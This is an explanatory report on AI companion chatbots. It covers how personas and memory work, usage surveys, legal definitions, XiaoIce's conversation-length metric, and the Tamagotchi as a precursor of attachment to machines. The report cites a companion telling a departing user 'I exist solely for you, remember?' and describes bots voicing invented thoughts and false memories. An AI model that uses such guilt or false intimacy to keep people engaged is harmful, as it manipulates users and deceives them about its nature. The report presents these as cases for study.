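# Social chatbots and AI companions: what they are, how they descend from virtual pets, and whether constant availability creates attachment

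## Background: chatbots, language models and who uses companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers, or a user adopts, as a lasting friend, partner or confidant. People write or speak to it through an app or website, and it answers as a character with its own name and manner. Its tone can be intimate. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) quotes an example from an audit of five major companion apps, in which a user writes that it is time to go and the companion replies, "I exist solely for you, remember?"

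AI companions are a kind of social chatbot, a program whose purpose is conversation itself. According to De Freitas, they differ from ordinary assistants in that they reply warmly rather than neutrally, have no task to finish and are designed for a long relationship. Replika, one of the best-known products, gives each user a single companion. Character.AI hosts many characters, often from fiction, and users role-play with them. Some people also use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as companions, which makes companion users hard to count.

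### From text prediction to a character

The replies come from a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. (Strictly, the unit is the token, which is a word or a fragment of one.) In notation, the model computes

P(next token | all the tokens so far).

If the text so far is "My boss shouted at me again and I feel", the model might give "awful" a probability of 0.2, "so" 0.15 and "like" 0.1, and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. Software then draws one token at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A sixty-word reply takes about eighty rounds.

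Training sets the probability that a language model gives each possible next token. Developers first run the model over an enormous quantity of human writing and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. Later, people or other models compare two candidate replies in a conversation and pick the better one, and the developers adjust the model so that replies like it become more likely. If the judges favour warmth and agreement, the model's replies become warmer and more agreeable.

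This is enough to produce a persona, the stable character that a chatbot presents. The company, or the user who designs the character, writes a passage of instructions, and software places it ahead of the user's first message. It might state that the character is Mia, 26, a night-shift nurse with a dry sense of humour who is fond of the user. The model then continues the text, and the likely continuation is the sort of thing Mia would write. Anyone can rewrite the instructions in a minute, but training is expensive and affects every character that runs on the same model. A company that replaces the model can therefore change Mia's manner without editing her description.

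The model keeps no record of a conversation, so each time the user sends a message, the app submits its instructions and the earlier messages again along with the new one. The context window is the most text the model can process at once. Recent models accept hundreds of thousands of words, but longer texts cost more to process, so an app may submit much less than the maximum, and anything it leaves out has no influence on the reply.

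Companion apps usually rely on stored notes to remember a user. After a conversation, the app saves a few notes in an ordinary database, such as that the user's sister is called Ana and that a job interview is due on Tuesday. Before a later reply, the software looks up the notes that seem relevant and inserts them into the text the model reads. The interview note lets the companion ask on Tuesday evening how the interview went. If the note is missing, the model may still confidently describe a false memory, because a plausible false memory can be as probable a continuation of the text as a true one.

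The model runs only when software sends it text, and it stops when the reply is complete. Between one user's messages, the same model may serve many other users. A chatbot playing an affectionate character is likely to produce the sentence "I was thinking about you all day," but no such thinking took place. Some apps send the first message, after a timer or some other rule on the company's server starts the model.

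Users see none of this machinery in the chat, only replies that look like a person's. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human thoughts or feelings to something that is not human, is older than language models. Users credited ELIZA, a 1966 program that worked by simple pattern matching, with understanding them. Companion products invite anthropomorphism. De Freitas describes companions that behave as though they had problems, vulnerabilities and a mental life, and calls them "sentient" only in the sense that users perceive an inner life in them. Such perceptions are common even among children who use ordinary assistants. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, found that a quarter of those who had discussed their feelings with an AI said it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do. These children may not believe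 that the program has a mind, only that its replies suit them.

### Measuring loneliness, and finding out what causes it

Much of the research on companions is about loneliness. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) defines loneliness as a subjective feeling of isolation, whatever the size of a person's social network. Liu and colleagues therefore measured loneliness and social isolation separately when they surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. They used the short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale for loneliness and another questionnaire for social isolation.

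The short form of the UCLA (University of California, Los Angeles) scale has eight statements, such as "I lack companionship." Respondents answer never, rarely, sometimes or often, which score from 1 to 4. Two statements describe a sociable person and are scored in reverse. Totals range from 8 to 32, and a higher total means more loneliness. None of the statements contains the word "lonely", which helps with people reluctant to apply it to themselves. Other researchers ask directly how often a person feels lonely, and results from the two methods are not interchangeable.

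Common Sense Media found that 54% of the children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Heavy use might make children lonelier, lonely children might turn to AI, or something else, such as a change of school, might lead to both. Common Sense Media warns that a single survey isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

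A panel survey improves on this by asking the same people the same questions several times. Researchers can check whether people who used companions more in the spring were lonelier in the autumn than their spring loneliness scores would predict. This helps establish the order of events, but it doesn't rule out other causes. For example, someone whose relationship ends in April may download a companion in May and report more loneliness in June, even if the companion did not contribute to it.

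In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who uses the companion. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average at the start, even in ways that nobody measured. If they later differ by more than luck would explain, the difference must come from what the researchers had them do. But trials tend to be short, and they assign companions to people who might never have chosen one. In a panel study, researchers can spend a year or more following people who chose one themselves.

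The comparison group matters as much as random assignment. The strongest evidence so far for the worry that companions replace human contact comes from a four-week trial and a 12-month panel. De Freitas points out that neither compared users with people who used no AI. In another experiment, researchers assigned some people to text daily with a chatbot and others to text with a randomly chosen human peer. The participants with human partners had brief face-to-face contact beforehand, so the groups differed in more than whether they texted a chatbot or a person.

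### How many people use companions

Companies and officials publish large user counts, but "user" can mean several things. A registered user is anyone who has ever opened an account. A monthly active user has used the product at least once in a given month. Registered totals fall only if the company deletes accounts, while active totals rise and fall with the product's popularity.

Character.AI shows how hard it is to count users. In a complaint filed in January, the Kentucky Attorney General's Office (2026) put the service at over 20 million monthly active users. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* had given the same figure "as of February" the year before, so the complaint may repeat a count that was almost a year old. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), published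 in November, reported more than 21 million accounts in the United States alone, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. This total isn't comparable to the number of monthly active users, because an account may have been unused for years and one person may hold two. The figure for minors is presumably based on the ages in account records, in which case it omits children who entered an adult's date of birth.

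| Product | Number | What it counts | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | over 20 million | monthly active users | Kentucky Attorney General's Office, January 2026 |
| Character.AI | over 21 million | US accounts | California Attorney General's Office, November 2026 |
| Character.AI | 28 million | active users, period not stated | De Freitas, 2026 |
| Replika | over 30 million | registered users, August 2024 | Liu and colleagues, from the company's report |
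| Replika | 2.5 million | "users", not defined | De Freitas, 2026 |
| Chai | 4 million | "users", not defined | De Freitas, 2026 |
| XiaoIce (China) | over 660 million | "users", not defined | De Freitas, 2026 |

The two Replika figures differ by a factor of twelve. If the smaller one counts active users, most people who ever signed up have stopped using it. De Freitas gives no date or source for the numbers, and the XiaoIce total in particular is best read as a rough indication of scale.

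Few Character.AI users pay for it. According to PYMNTS, the company earned most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly subscription, and its revenue in 2025 was running at about $30 million a year. Even if all of that had come from subscriptions, there would be about 250,000 subscribers, a little over 1% of the 20 million active users.

Surveys of the general population avoid the problem of dormant accounts and include people who use an assistant as a companion. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. The most common purpose was searching for information, at 42% of all adults. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults used them for emotional support or advice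 and 4%, or around 10 million people, for companionship. Since only half of adults use chatbots, that is roughly one chatbot user in five for emotional support or advice and one in twelve for companionship. Younger adults use chatbots more, and one in five adults under 30 gets emotional support from them, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

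Even people who use dedicated companion products often start for reasons other than companionship. Liu and colleagues recruited adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. About 31% had started out of curiosity about the technology, 26% for entertainment and 12% for companionship. The participants came from an online research panel, whose members may be more curious about new software than most people, so the exact split may not hold for all users.

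The best-known figure for teenagers is much higher. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (Common Sense Media, July 2025) reports a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about half did so regularly. The survey's broad definition explains much of this. According to *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (Axios, 2025), the researchers described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" and included tools like ChatGPT and Claude, so a teenager who had chatted with ChatGPT for fun could reasonably answer yes.

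A few months later McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, asked 1,458 US teenagers of the same ages about specific uses instead. Of these, 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. De Freitas reports that 12% of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had also used companions for emotional or mental health support, so the two surveys conflict less than the headlines suggest. It is now common for American teenagers to try a chatbot that can act as a friend, but only a minority turn to one for comfort.

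This use may be growing. In the Common Sense Media survey of March 2026, 37% of the children who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and 40% had practised conversations or social skills. Part of the rise from 12% comes from the question, because discussing a personal problem is a broader category than seeking emotional support, and part comes from leaving out children who do not use AI. Only 13% of the AI users discussed their feelings with it at least weekly, including 5% who did so daily, and 14% did so less than once a month. These figures are shares of children, not of conversations, and a few daily users can account for more conversations than many children who tried it once.

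When Common Sense Media asked all the children who they would go to first about their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among those who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot.

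## What separates a social chatbot from a task chatbot

Surveys of companion use disagree partly because researchers define companions differently. One influential distinction comes from the Microsoft engineers who built XiaoIce, a chatbot the company launched in China in 2014, and needed a way to tell whether it was doing its job. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) compares XiaoIce with programs that answer questions and carry out tasks, and concludes that XiaoIce needs a different measure of success.

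### Ending a conversation or prolonging it

A task chatbot talks with a user to complete a request. Shum and colleagues describe research systems of the 1990s that looked up flights and reserved airline tickets. Such a program has to recognise what the user wants, ask for missing details such as the date, and return a result. Every extra question takes the user's time, so designers try to make it finish in as few exchanges as possible. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa cover far more subjects, but their designers also want them to end the conversation once they have answered.

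By contrast, Shum and colleagues wanted a social chatbot like XiaoIce to meet people's needs for communication, affection and a sense of belonging. They describe a program that takes its time, offers opinions and brings up new topics to keep the user talking.

Each type has its own score. Designers of task chatbots use the task success rate:

task success rate = requests completed ÷ requests attempted

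For social chatbots, Shum and colleagues proposed conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges in one conversation:

CPS = total exchanges ÷ number of conversations

If three conversations last 4, 10 and 55 turns, the average conversation-turns per session (CPS) is 69 ÷ 3 = 23. Shum and colleagues expected a web search to take one turn, a personal assistant one to three, a task such as travel planning three to seven, and a social chatbot ten or more.

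In one example, a user asked XiaoIce for the time. An assistant would have given the time and stopped. XiaoIce knew the answer but first replied with a related remark, meant to draw out why the user was asking. It gave the correct time only at the end, and then asked whether the user was planning a trip.

Suppose this conversation took six exchanges. XiaoIce and the assistant both completed the request, so both have a task success rate of 100%, but the assistant has a CPS of 1 and XiaoIce has a CPS of 6. The assistant's designers would regard the five additional exchanges as waste, while XiaoIce's designers would regard them as the goal. Now suppose the user gives up after three exchanges and looks at a clock. XiaoIce's task success rate falls to zero, but its CPS is 3, three times the assistant's. CPS alone can't show whether a user is enjoying a longer conversation or struggling to get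 an answer.

Social and task chatbots can both carry out tasks, but they differ in what counts as success. When a user asks XiaoIce for the area of China, it answers 3.71 million square miles and adds that this is about the size of the United States. A task chatbot could give the same answer. XiaoIce's designers added the comparison to make the number easier to grasp and the reply more like a person's.

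### Why the designers averaged over months

A designer can easily get a high number of conversation turns per session (CPS) in the short term. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that keeps replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" The user rephrases the message, which adds another exchange, but few people want to talk to such a program again.

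Zhou and colleagues therefore optimised XiaoIce for *expected* CPS, meaning its long-run average, which they estimated from conversations with millions of users, typically over one to six months. Bland replies should lower the score over that period, because the users who return have shorter conversations.

Measuring over a long period also avoids penalizing useful features that shorten some conversations, such as switching off the bedroom light on request. Zhou and colleagues argue that such skills make XiaoIce more trustworthy and strengthen the user's bond with it, so people talk to it more in the long run. The average CPS stayed at 23 from 2016 to 2018 while the company added many of these skills, which is consistent with their argument. But they also improved XiaoIce's conversation in those years, and they credit those improvements with keeping the score up.

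Averaging CPS over months only partly solves the problem. A bored user who returns for short chats lowers the average, but one who leaves for good adds no more conversations to it. If mostly bored users leave, CPS can even rise. Zhou and colleagues also tracked the number of active users, which should reveal departures. But they counted all subscribers as active, so the 660 million active users they reported for July 2018 may include people who added XiaoIce to a messaging app and never wrote to it again.

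The paper's main result is that XiaoIce averaged 23 conversation turns per session (CPS), compared with a measured 9 for conversations between people, 1 to 3 for personal assistants and 14.6 for Amazon's Alexa systems. The Alexa figure presumably refers to the experimental "social bots" that competed in a contest Amazon organised, because Alexa is ordinarily a personal assistant. The numbers come from different groups of people in different settings, so they show roughly how much longer XiaoIce's conversations were but little about why. XiaoIce's rise from a CPS of 5 in 2014 to 23 in 2016 is also hard to interpret, because its audience grew from 2.9 million to 150 million over the same period.

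An average can also hide a few extreme conversations. XiaoIce's longest text conversation lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns, about four a minute, which adds as much to the total as 310 average conversations. Shum and colleagues present long sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives. Zhou and colleagues list the same conversation and add that they set a 30-minute timeout on each session to make people take breaks for their health. A high CPS shows that people keep talking, but it doesn't measure whether they benefit.

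### Purpose, design, use and relationship

Shum and colleagues define a social chatbot by its purpose. This definition works well when a company builds one program for one job, but it is harder to apply now that the same software does many jobs. Even XiaoIce's system powered customer-service bots from 2015, including those of the convenience-store chain Lawson and the online marketplace Tokopedia. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), companions and assistants increasingly run on the same architectures, so a companion differs from an assistant in its relational purpose and the configuration that serves it.

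But the company and the user may have different purposes. A company may sell a general-purpose assistant, and a user may then instruct it to act as an affectionate character. Whether the result is an assistant or a companion depends on whose purpose counts.

Other researchers distinguish social chatbots by their design. In the 2000s, the computer scientists Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard used the term "relational agent" for a computer program or device built to form and maintain a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user. In *Social-Oriented Communication with AI Companions*, Bayor, Weinert and colleagues (2025) define their subject more narrowly, including only conversational programs based on generative AI and built for companionship and friendship. They interviewed 36 Replika users to learn about the benefits and drawbacks of such conversations.

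Bayor and colleagues distinguish task-oriented from social-oriented communication by style, verbal cues, manner, priority and content. Task-oriented communication is formal and purposeful, minimizes time and effort, and sticks to the task. Social-oriented communication is informal, allows more emotion, puts the relationship first and turns to private subjects. An online shop's bot may use technology as advanced as a companion's, but a customer who opens it to complain about a late parcel is still communicating in a task-oriented way.

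A company's intentions for its product can be hard to know, so researchers often rely on what the company offers or advertises. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) defines an AI companion as conversational AI that offers social companionship, which may resemble friendship, mentorship, family or romance. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examines five apps marketed as companions. Advertising is easy to check, but a company can change it without changing the product.

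*Playing Games with My Heart* defines "AI companionship" broadly, as the use of chatbots to build simulated relationships, including through role-play, emotional support and personal advice. By this definition, someone who asks ChatGPT how to handle a quarrel with a sister could be engaged in AI companionship. Defining companionship by use also includes chatbots that aren't marketed as companions. According to *Large Language Lovers* (2026), general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have been gaining popularity for emotional support and companionship, compared with products built for role-play.

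The most demanding definition concerns the relationship. Banks and Li developed it in a scoping review, a survey of how researchers use a concept, which covered 71 works and appeared in 2025. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) and *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) both adopt it. Machine companionship, in this definition, is a connection between a human and a machine that meets four conditions:

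- it is autotelic, meaning that the person values it for its own sake;
- the human and the machine coordinate with each other;
- it unfolds over time;
- the person experiences it as positive.

A user's connection with a social chatbot has to develop over time and be valued for itself. One pleasant evening is too short for that, and someone who returns every day only to have emails corrected is using the connection as a means to something else.

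The definition looks less secure when researchers try to measure it. In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) wrote questionnaire items based on the definition, gave them to 467 people who used AI companions, and tested the questionnaire on a second sample of 249. The answers formed two groups rather than one for each of the four conditions. One group covered feeling inspired, fulfilled and improved by the exchange, and the other covered feeling in step with the machine. Further analysis suggested two patterns of companionship, one in which the connection is its own reward and one that is partly instrumental. If the partly instrumental pattern is real companionship, the definition is too strict in requiring people to value the connection for its own sake.

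Under this definition, machine companionship must also be a positive experience, which excludes anyone who talks to a companion every night, feels worse for it and can't stop. Researchers who use the definition to choose participants would leave out some of the people most likely to come to harm.

### The definitions in law

Legislators have to define companions before any complaint arises, so that companies know whether a law applies to them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that hold human-like conversations and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

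SB 243 has three exclusions:

- **Business bots**, if people use them only for customer service, a company's operations, productivity, internal research or technical help.
- **Video-game bots**, if they can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
- **Stand-alone voice speakers**, if they neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor tend to produce replies that stir emotion.

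The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers AI systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship, whether intimate, romantic or platonic. The system must do so by remembering earlier interactions and the user's preferences, asking questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user, and keeping up a continuing dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes customer-service systems, companies' internal tools, and products designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

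The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, describes California's law as capability-based and New York's as behaviour-based. FPF's *The Rest of the West*, which compares California with Oregon and Washington, warns that a capability test could cover tutoring systems, coaching tools and general-purpose chatbots even if companionship is not their main function. FPF's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition slightly broader than New York's because it mentions neither memory nor unprompted questions.

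California's definition could cover an assistant that almost nobody uses for company, because the test is whether it could meet a social need. New York's requires all three behaviours, so companies may be able to avoid it. On a literal reading, a company could keep the memory and the intimate conversation but fall outside the definition by removing the unprompted questions about feelings, a change its users might hardly notice.

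Some states regulate chatbots without separating social ones from task ones. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. The broadest laws, in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, cover any conversational AI open to the public that primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not it sustains a relationship.

### Six hard cases

The table applies each definition to six borderline cases. "Purpose" means the company's purpose, as in Shum and colleagues' contrast. "Design" means the company built the program for a lasting social relationship. "Use" means someone turns to it for company or emotional support. "Relationship" is Banks and Li's definition. The two legal columns follow the wording of the statutes, which a court might interpret differently.

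| Case | Purpose | Design | Use | Relationship | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa on a speaker | No | No | If the owner talks to it for company | Possible | Excluded if it neither sustains a relationship nor tends to stir emotion | No |
| Customer-service bot with a friendly manner | No | No | Rarely | Unlikely | Excluded if customer service is its only use | Excluded if customer service is its only use |
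| Therapy chatbot | Unclear | Partly | Yes | If the user values the bond for itself | Probably | If it shows all three behaviours |
| Video-game character | Usually no | Usually no | If the player seeks its company | Possible | Excluded if it can talk only about the game | If it shows all three behaviours |
| Tamagotchi | No, because it cannot converse | Yes as a relational agent, otherwise no | Yes, though it is not a chatbot | Possible | No | No |
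| General-purpose assistant whose user calls it a partner | No | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |

A friendly customer-service bot is the easiest case to classify. It may greet customers by name and add a smiling emoticon, but the company still uses it for tasks, so a bot's manner is a poor guide to its type. Of Bayor and colleagues' five features, priority and content are more reliable. However, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, the laws in Oregon and Washington leave it uncertain whether a service system that retains information and personalises its replies counts as a companion.

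Alexa shows the main weakness of defining companions by use. The same speaker may be a kitchen timer in one home and the only voice someone hears in another, so it would be a companion only in the second. That describes the two households accurately, but it doesn't help the manufacturer classify its product. California's exclusion for speakers depends on what the device does, so a new version that remembered last week's conversation and replied tenderly could lose the exclusion even if the hardware stayed the same.

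Therapy chatbots don't fit neatly into the contrast between task chatbots, which aim to end a conversation, and social chatbots, which aim to prolong it. The conversation is the treatment, so cutting it short defeats the purpose. But a good therapist hopes that the patient will eventually need less therapy, and a high CPS might reflect either a patient who is working hard or one who is making no progress. Task success rate would be a better measure if designers could define recovery. Neither New York's law nor California's has an exclusion that clearly covers therapy chatbots. FPF notes that Oregon's law excludes systems that support patient care services, which may exempt some therapy chatbots.

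In California, whether a video-game character legally counts as a companion chatbot depends on what it can discuss. A fantasy shopkeeper who talks only about swords and prices is outside the definition. If the studio replaces the script with a language model and the shopkeeper can also discuss the player's divorce, the exclusion for games no longer applies, and the character may count as a companion chatbot even if the studio never meant anyone to befriend it. New York has no exclusion for games, but its definition requires a chatbot to ask unprompted questions about feelings, which few shopkeepers would do.

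The Tamagotchi is a small electronic pet whose owner feeds and cleans it by pressing buttons. It cannot hold a conversation, so both statutes and any definition of a chatbot exclude it. The terms "relational agent" and "machine companionship" can include it because neither requires language, so they are better suited to studying the bond between people and machines than to classifying chatbots. A definition based on conversation would put the Tamagotchi and Replika in unrelated categories, although people may grow fond of either.

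The most serious problem for definitions based on purpose and design is that they put an assistant that a user calls a partner in the same category as a program that books flights. It is also unclear whether New York's law covers such an assistant. The company could say that it designed and marketed the assistant primarily for efficiency or research, but a product advertised for any task might not qualify for that exclusion. California's broad definition works better here. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, states that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots, and notes that many of them speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats.

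### Is a companion a product or a use?

*We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes "Vera", a pseudonym for a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began using AI in 2023 for small jobs, such as calculating the calories in her dogs' food. She found Claude personable. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait. In November 2025 she and Theodore, a persona of Claude with a biography and a taste for woodworking, declared their love for each other. She has a human husband who works a lot, and her friends and family live in another country.

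A customised general-purpose assistant became Vera's companion over many conversations, so a survey of companion-app users would have missed her. Her account can't show how common this is. Tait also quotes Theodore's statements about the relationship, but Claude produced those in character.

The second couple in Tait's article is even harder to fit into a definition based on products. Rob, a software engineer, talks to a character called Lani on a platform he wrote himself, which draws on several language models at once. Lani has no marketing or terms of service, and Rob is both the designer and the user.

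Curiosity was a common reason for starting in Liu and colleagues' survey, and a person who opens Replika twice out of curiosity has used a companion product without having machine companionship in Banks and Li's sense.

People may also have such a relationship with a chatbot without giving companionship as their main reason for using it. In the survey reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their primary reason, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Among participants who had given a different primary reason, the share was still 46.8%. Counting companion users by their primary reason may therefore miss many of them, though counting by their descriptions may include people who use "friend" as a figure of speech for a chatbot they enjoy using.

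Some participants also donated their chat logs, and 92.9% of these donors had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. Among those whose primary reason for using a chatbot was not companionship, the figure was 47.8%. If both percentages describe the same group of donors, at least 86% of the donors must have named companionship as their primary reason, compared with 11.8% of all participants. People willing to share their chats may be unusually attached to their chatbots, so the survey answers are a better guide to how common companionship is.

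*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* distinguishes companionability from companionship. A machine is *companionable* if its design, or a person's perception of it, makes it suitable for lasting and pleasurable exchange. *Companionship* is the connection that may then develop. A company can design a product to be companionable, but whether companionship develops depends on the user. As products, companions and assistants therefore differ in degree. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of ChatGPT and Replika users, similarly places the two products on a spectrum.

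"Companion" is best understood as a way of using a chatbot, and a companion product as one that a company builds or markets to encourage that use. Researchers who want to know how companions affect people should look for this use in any chatbot, including those not sold as companions. Those who study how companies encourage attachment have good reason to examine companion products, because they reflect the companies' design and marketing choices.

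Lawmakers have a harder task because they are concerned about how people use chatbots but can regulate only the product. California defines a companion chatbot by how it could be used. A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, uses the same definition but exempts companies that provide a companion chatbot only to their own staff, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). That exemption would have little point if the definition covered only virtual friends and romantic partners. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Raine had been using ChatGPT before his death.

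## How the Tamagotchi and other virtual pets won attachment

The Tamagotchi isn't a chatbot, but it is useful for studying how people come to care about machines. Its owners took it to school, worried about it and sometimes mourned it, even though it never spoke to them. Researchers have offered several explanations for this attachment, most of which concern the work of looking after it.

### Keeping a Tamagotchi alive

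The Japanese toy company Bandai released the Tamagotchi in November 1996. It was a plastic egg on a short chain, with a small black-and-white screen and three buttons for choosing an icon, confirming and cancelling. When the owner set the clock, an egg appeared on the screen and hatched about five minutes later.

The pet's program kept a few numbers and changed them as time passed. Hunger and happiness each had a row of hearts that slowly emptied. Meals refilled the hunger hearts, and games or snacks refilled the happiness hearts. Snacks also made the pet heavier, and too many made it ill. The pet left droppings around the screen and could fall ill if the owner didn't clean them up. When it was ill, a skull appeared beside it, and it would usually refuse food and games until the owner gave it medicine.

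The device beeped when the pet wanted attention. Sometimes it beeped even though neither row of hearts was empty, and the owner was supposed to scold the pet, which raised a separate discipline meter. The owner therefore had to check the screen each time to find out what, if anything, was wrong.

Half a day of neglect could kill the pet in the original versions of the Tamagotchi. If a girl fed it at breakfast and left the toy in a drawer, its hearts emptied during the morning and the device beeped with no one there to respond. Droppings collected, the pet fell ill, and by evening it might be dead. The Japanese toy then showed a ghost and a gravestone, and the English-language one showed an angel. Pressing two buttons together produced a new egg.

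Care also determined how the pet grew up. The first model had six possible adult forms, and better care early on led to a happier, cleverer adult that needed less attention.

Unlike most games, the Tamagotchi kept running while the player was away. *Purr-ogrammed love* (Dodd, Fowler and Lottridge, 2025), a review of research on virtual pets, contrasts it with the puzzle game Candy Crush, in which nothing happens until the player comes back. Owners could stop the original Tamagotchi's clock by opening the time-setting screen, but the toy had no off switch. In *Join Us in Celebrating Tamagotchi's 30th Anniversary and 100 Million Units Shipped*, an interview published by Bandai's parent company, managing director Taro Tsuji explains that Bandai left the switch out to discourage users from leaving their pets alone.

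The developers first planned a wristwatch so that owners could wear the pet and care for it at all times, according to a Japanese press release from Bandai (2025). They settled on a chain after asking people in the street, and high school girls hung the toy from their schoolbags. Bandai attributes part of the toy's success to the decision to let the pet die, which made it seem alive.

The Tamagotchi was always with its owner, but it beeped on its own schedule, and the owner had to be available to it. An AI companion instead answers whenever the user writes. Many schools banned the Tamagotchi, and during school hours many children had their parents look after it. Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, recalls the beeping as background noise in business meetings.

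### How many people bought one

Published Tamagotchi sales figures range from 40 million to 100 million because they cover different periods. Bandai (2025), in a Japanese press release of 28 August, gives 40 million for the first two and a half years, after which the company stopped selling the toy until 2004. The often-repeated figure of "more than 98 million" comes from a July 2025 Bandai release and counts every model up to March 2025.

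| Up to | Total since 1996 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about mid-1999 | 40 million | Bandai, August 2025 |
| 2007 | 70 million | Bandai, November 2025 |
| March 2025 | 98.1 million | Bandai, July 2025 |
| July 2025 | 100 million | Bandai Namco |

The first figure is for toys sold and the other three are for toys shipped, which may include some that never left the shops. Bandai took a special loss of 6 billion yen in the year to March 1999, after the first boom collapsed and left it with a huge stock of unsold toys, according to *(Update) Japan's "Tamagotchi" Digital Pet Toy Marks 30th Anniversary* (2026).

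Sales, especially recent sales, are also a poor measure of attachment. Bandai attributes the current boom largely to adults who played with a Tamagotchi as children and to young people who wear one as a fashion accessory. Some fans clip one to a bag because it comes in the colour they associate with a favourite performer, and they may never feed the pet.

### Four behaviours that elicit attachment

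*Artificial Pets*, an encyclopedia article by Judith Donath, who studied social media and online identity at the MIT Media Lab, gives the best-known account of why people bond with virtual pets. Donath notes that many artificial pets are physically unremarkable. A cheap plastic egg with crude animations is not lovable to look at, so she argues that the pet's behaviour must produce the attachment. She names four behaviours that key-chain pets share with far more complex robots.

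- **Autonomy.** The pet appears to act on its own goals and feelings. Donath argues that people regard a machine that does exactly what they ask as only a machine, and begin to see a will in it when it does something else. A Tamagotchi that refuses its dinner is more convincing than one that always eats.
- **Dependence.** Most artificial pets begin as infants, and people instinctively look after the young. If the owner does nothing, the pet sickens or dies, so the owner feels responsible.
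- **Interaction.** Feeding, cleaning and playing become part of the owner's day. After spending so much time and effort on the pet, the owner has a stake in how it does.
- **Development.** The pet changes in response to the way its owner treats it. A healthy pet reflects well on the owner, who can take pride in it.

The pet's dependence gives the owner a reason to interact with it, the interaction makes the pet develop, and the results give the owner a reason to continue.

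Donath adds that the word "pet" changes how people judge the time they spend on a Tamagotchi. Leaving dinner to play a game looks obsessive, but owners who think of the Tamagotchi as an animal in need can leave with a clear conscience, because looking after an animal seems responsible.

Her account is plausible, but the successful pets have all four behaviours, so comparing them with each other can't show which behaviours are necessary. An experimenter would have to remove one at a time, for example by making a Tamagotchi that grew and played but never needed feeding. Donath makes this kind of comparison for a different feature, the off switch.

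### The off switch, and the body that came with it

Virtual pets also existed as programs for home computers, but Donath notes that these screen pets never came close to the popularity of key-chain pets. She identifies two differences. The owner could turn a screen pet off, which removed the urgency and broke the illusion that the pet was alive. A key-chain pet also had a body, so the owner could see the whole egg as the creature, rather than seeing only a picture produced by a program.

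Key-chain pets and screen pets differed in more than the off switch, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Key-chain pets might have done just as well with an off switch if people liked them for being small objects they could hold. A key-chain pet also cost 1,980 yen in Japan and went wherever its owner went, whereas a screen pet stayed on the desk and required a computer. Later Tamagotchis had a pause function, but comparing them with the originals isn't a clean test either, because Bandai changed many other features in the same years and aimed the toy at younger children.

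Donath's comparison is also about popularity, and an unpopular product can still win strong attachment from its buyers. The Petz series, made by the American company PF.Magic, is a good example. Its Dogz and Catz lived on a computer screen, where users stroked them with a hand-shaped cursor, fed them and trained them. *Virtual Babyz*, a 1999 paper by Stern, one of the company's developers, reports worldwide sales of over 2 million by 1998, about a twentieth of what Bandai sold in the first Tamagotchi boom.

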